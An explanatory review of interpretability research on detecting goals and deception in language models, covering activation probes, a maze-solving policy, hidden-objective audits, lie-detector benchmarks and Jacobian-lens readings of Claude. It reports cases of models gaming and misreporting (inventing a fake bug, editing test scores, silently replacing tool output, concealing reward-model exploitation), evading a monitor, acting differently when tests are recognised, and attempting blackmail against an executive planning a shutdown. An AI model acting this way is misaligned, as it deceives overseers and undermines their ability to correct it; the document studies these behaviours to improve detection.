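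Some patterns in a network's activations come from its input data. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a network whose two inputs always lie on a complicated curve. The network treats the inputs as unrelated, but anyone studying its activations would find the curve and might think it important. Human-written text similarly contains a lot of information about people's goals, so a feature for wanting revenge might be active only because the model is reading *Hamlet*. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cites earlier work in which the same directions represented an emotion whether it belonged to the user, another character or the model's own Assistant persona.

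Other patterns are by-products of the computation. Chughtai and Bushnaq's example is a layer of ten units that together approximate x², where only one direction out of ten matters to the output. A network with two units that computes the absolute value of x shows the same thing:

h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(−x)
output = h1 + h2

If x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, PCA attributes 80% of the variance to the difference h1 − h2 and 20% to the sum, even though the output depends only on the sum. The activations alone don't reveal this dependence, but the derivatives of the output do, because they are 1 for both units. A commenter on the post made the same point about the original example. The Jacobian lens is built from such derivatives, so the criticism applies less to it than to PCA or an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

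Several commenters thought the title went too far. One argued that it is useful to know that a model represents "red" and "square", even if the model has a separate feature for each and the sparse autoencoder finds a single "red square" feature. Chughtai and Bushnaq's side replied that the same defence would work for raw units, which contain all the information and still explain very little. They accept that the argument isn't conclusive, which is why the title has "may be". Another commenter raised a problem that matters more for goals. Interpretability can show what a model is doing, but it's much harder to detect that a value the model ought to have is missing. For example, a model that was indifferent to harming people might have no feature for indifference.

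### Why a goal might have to be readable

There is also an argument that important goals should be easy to read. A goal that shapes many kinds of behaviour has to reach many later circuits. Those circuits have fixed weights, so the goal needs to arrive in a consistent format, and a consistent format is easier for an outside probe to learn.

Gurnee and colleagues' measurements give this argument some support. In the middle of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next MLP layer amplified J-lens vectors roughly ten times as strongly as random directions, but it amplified the output directions of single MLP units no more than random ones. Some of this difference is expected because the researchers defined J-lens vectors by their effects on the output. They also removed the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that were best at passing J-lens vectors from one token to another. The rate at which the model reported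 an injected concept then fell from 54% of trials to 9%, while removing the same number of random heads did not reduce it. Removing the selected heads changed the model's next-word prediction at only 5% of positions. Many parts of the model therefore seem to share the concepts that the lens can read.

The argument depends on the goal existing as something that circuits can read. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that searches through possible moves and often plays discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks. But the program needs no internal representation of a discovered attack, because the search can produce each one separately. Smith and colleagues don't think language models are likely to work in exactly this way, but the example shows that a system's behaviour can have a pattern with no single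 internal cause. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) argues that researchers should first work out how descriptions such as "it is deceiving us" relate to the algorithms that a model runs.

### The cheese or the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal in a small network that had learned to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze.

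The team noticed several channels halfway through the network whose activations seemed to depend mainly on the position of the cheese. A channel here is a grid of activations, laid out like a rough map. The team's blog post of the same name describes replacing these activations with those from another maze. The mouse behaved much as before if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and quite differently if it wasn't.

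They could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55, near a chosen square, to a positive value. They measured how likely the network was to follow the path to that square, adjusted for the path's length. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels they had identified. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

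The experiment shows that the network uses these channels, but they may represent where the cheese is and not that the mouse should go there. A mouse that avoided cheese would need the same information. The tendency to approach the cheese might lie entirely in the weights of later layers, which are the same in every maze. Correlational methods have this problem in general because they need something that varies. If a network always has the same goal, no difference in its activity between inputs will correspond to having the goal or not.

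The maze network also shows how two goals can coincide. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer can be read as instructions to go up, down, left or right. These instructions led to the cheese when it was in the top-right area, but often led to the top right even when the cheese was elsewhere. In mazes like those used in training, the channels would have looked like evidence that the network's goal was to reach the cheese. The difference showed only in unfamiliar mazes, which the researchers could build because both candidate goals were easy to think of.

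### A model with a hidden objective

When a goal is constant within one model, one way to get variation is to compare two models. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then tested whether auditors could discover it with or without access to the model's internals. They taught the model that reward models, the networks that score replies during training, have fixed biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

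Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to this model and to a version without the hidden objective. They checked the lens's top 25 entries at the start of each reply for the words "reward" and "bias." In the model with the objective, the words appeared across all three kinds of prompt, including unrelated ones such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in the comparison model. The logit lens found neither word in the model with the objective.

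This is a success for reading a middle layer, but it was easier than an ordinary audit because the researchers already knew the objective when they chose the two words. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice them among entries such as "assistant" and "chat" and guess what they meant. Training had also made reward models a prominent subject for the model, so the words could have appeared even if it was not pursuing the objective at that moment. A more direct test would be to remove these directions and see whether the model stops adding chocolate to the banana bread.

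A second model shows why this matters. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained it in stages, first on documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks and then on the tasks themselves. Gurnee and colleagues gave each stage 40 ordinary programming requests and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the lens:

| Stage of training | Behaviour | Deception words in the lens |
|---|---|---|
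| Comparison model, with neither step | Ordinary | Almost none |
| After the documents | Not yet trained by reward to cheat | Many |
| After reinforcement learning on programming | Often cheats, with broader misbehaviour | More |
| After safety training | Behaves well in chats but still misbehaves in longer programming tasks | Fewer, but still present |

These counts come from replies that the researchers forced to begin with "I", where the signal was strongest. One request was only for a function to check credit-card numbers. The words were already common when the model had only read about cheating, so they may partly reflect what it had read. But they became more common after it learned to cheat, and they didn't appear on requests unrelated to programming, where the model had no tendency to misbehave. Both facts suggest the lens was also detecting something about the model's disposition.

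### Probes for deception

Deception should be easier to label than a goal because people can compare a statement with the truth, although a false statement may be a mistake. Smith and colleagues define *strategic deception* as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They focus on it because a model that deceives strategically could also behave well whenever it is tested. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that reading internal representations is therefore more promising than watching behaviour alone.

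Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect deception. In one of their test scenarios, designed by other researchers, a model acts as a trading bot and receives an illegal tip. If the model trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested probes on arguments that models generated for right and wrong answers to factual questions. The probes did no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion weights, but reached 70–80% accuracy in models with more than 7 billion and over 90% in versions trained to reason. The researchers also removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, and found about 20 that encoded deception in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones.

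So many directions make it less likely that these models have a single internal signal for deception. Arguments for wrong answers differ from arguments for right ones in many other ways, including their facts and how well their steps fit together, and any of these differences could help a probe succeed.

### Is it really deception?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda wrote the most detailed criticism of how researchers test deception detectors. They argue that we lack examples we can confidently label as strategic deception. Chughtai had earlier helped develop the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

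Deception can be a reflex, as when a threatened opossum plays dead, or a strategy, as when a poker player bluffs to mislead the other players. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this to conceal the favouritism, or just acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants. The summaries would look the same either way, but they would be useful examples for training a detector of strategic deception only if the model had planned the concealment.

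Researchers often get models to lie by giving them a role, but the model may then be writing fiction without intending to mislead anyone. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to play a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, and it wrote stage directions between the lines of dialogue. When asked who would be most likely to write prompts like those in this test, it very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, which it rarely did for prompts from real products. The trading scenario has the same weakness.

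A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. In the role-playing tests, by contrast, asking the model to stop almost always worked. If a researcher labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini gives another answer elsewhere, the label might be wrong, since Gemini may believe the statement when it makes it.

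In these cases the problem is the labels, so a more accurate probe wouldn't solve it. One solution is to use only cases in which the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. But then a detector could succeed by recognising written plans to deceive, since every deceptive example would contain one. These examples couldn't show whether it would also detect a model that deceived without writing down its intention.

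Smith and colleagues don't consider the task hopeless. They suggest changing what the model has reason to believe and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly, just as one could test whether a dog still whines at the door when its owner is clearly sceptical. They also recommend studying models that take actions, because an action can contradict a statement more convincingly than another statement can. In a reply to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a researcher who works on lie detection agreed that these difficulties had slowed progress but remained optimistic.

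### New kinds of lie

Detectors have done poorly in broader tests. On Liars' Bench, a benchmark built by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), they failed to generalise from one type of lie to another. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, suspected that earlier detectors had failed because they were trained on lies the model hadn't written itself. They collected about 200,000 examples, mostly of models' own answers, from eight model families in 12 settings, including pretending to be bad at chess and changing an answer to agree with the user.

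They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?", and the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Detectors trained on one false claim of inability worked on another, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looked like.

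These detectors adjusted the model's weights and read its answer, so the experiment doesn't directly test linear probes. But probes learn from the same kind of labels, and those were unreliable here too. About a quarter of the original labels changed when Hopkins and colleagues had another model check them against the full records. Asking a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, whether there had been a lie gave an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, but some of the lies were easy to spot from the text because the model being tested had instructions to lie.

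*Did you lie* describes 13 models that researchers trained to lie, with evidence from their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie than on models only prompted to lie. Among the prompted models, detectors worked better on the more capable ones.

Even good results on these tests would leave deceptive intent largely unexamined. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* notes that most of the lies in the lie-detection contest it reviews concerned facts that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. A misleading judgement about which evidence matters would be much harder to check.

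### Auditing Claude with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens avoids the need for labelled examples of deception because researchers build it from ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues used it to reread transcripts from Anthropic's safety tests:

| What the model did | Words in the lens |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in some software, then inserted a fake one to report | "Panic" as it changed course, and "fake" as it began to add the bug |
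| Edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system | "Manipulation" and "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without mentioning it | "Hiding" and "secret" |
| Ignored false search results that a tester had planted | "Fake", "injection" and "fraud" |

In the case of the invented bug, "fake" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything that suggested deception. Nobody had trained the lens on examples of fabrication.

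But the same word can mean different things. "Fake" referred to the model's own bug in one transcript and to someone else's search results in another. Gurnee and colleagues think that "hiding" reflected the instructions, which described the tool calls as private. The cases are also a small selection, so they don't show how often such words appear when a model is behaving honestly. A developer would need to know that to use the lens as an alarm.

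Gurnee and colleagues tested more systematically whether the lens can detect when a model recognizes a test. At each position in a transcript, they compared the lens's scores for "fictional" and "simulation" with its scores for 100 unrelated words. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, this relative score fell on all 11 sets of tests, clearly on eight. But scores for tests and real use overlapped considerably. Of 16 sets of tests, 12 scored higher on average than real programming sessions, and only ten scored higher than ordinary conversations.

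### Removing the signs of test recognition

The best evidence that these readings matter comes from a blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair. As the model read the messages, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal", then "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early on.

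The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, 30 for each of six versions of the prompt, although the lens had found words like "leverage". Those words showed that the model represented the opportunity for blackmail, but they don't establish that it intended blackmail, because a model also needs to represent an opportunity to reject it.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the J-lens vectors for about 30 words and word fragments connected with tests and fiction. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model now attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%). It still refused in most runs, often on the grounds that blackmail would be wrong whatever its situation.

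The increase from 0 to 13 is unlikely to be chance, although a true rate of up to about 2% could also produce no blackmail in 180 runs. The increase suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test, and that the test would have understated the risk without the intervention. Because the modified model was compared only with the unmodified one, some of the effect might come from disturbing the model in general. Removing the same number of unrelated directions would help to show how much, as the random controls did in amnesic probing.

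Another experiment linked concepts readable in the lens to honesty. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. On a scale from 0 (admits the invention) to 1 (presents it as real), its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more common in the lens. Removing the vectors for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score unchanged.

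On a second test, in which the model's instructions contained a hidden order to mislead the user, the training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the relevant vectors from the trained model raised the score only to 0.23, and removing them from the original model made it more deceptive. So some of the improvement on this test must depend on concepts missing from the researchers' list, or on changes the lens can't detect.

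### Misbehaviour that has become routine

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as one auditing tool among several because it might miss some strategic or misaligned thinking. Claude could continue a Spanish passage or break lines at the right length without using the concepts that the lens displayed. They warn that a misaligned behaviour might also bypass the J-space if the model had practised it enough. The lens could also miss a plan whose main idea has no one-word name.

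Detectors do poorly when lying is trained into a model, which fits this warning but doesn't confirm it. Those detectors used other methods, and they might have failed because the lies differed from their training examples in some other way. The model that learned to cheat at programming is evidence against the warning, since reinforcement learning made the deception words in its lens more common. But that training may not have gone on long enough for cheating to become automatic. Researchers could test this by rewarding the same misbehaviour for longer and checking whether the words become less common while the behaviour continues.
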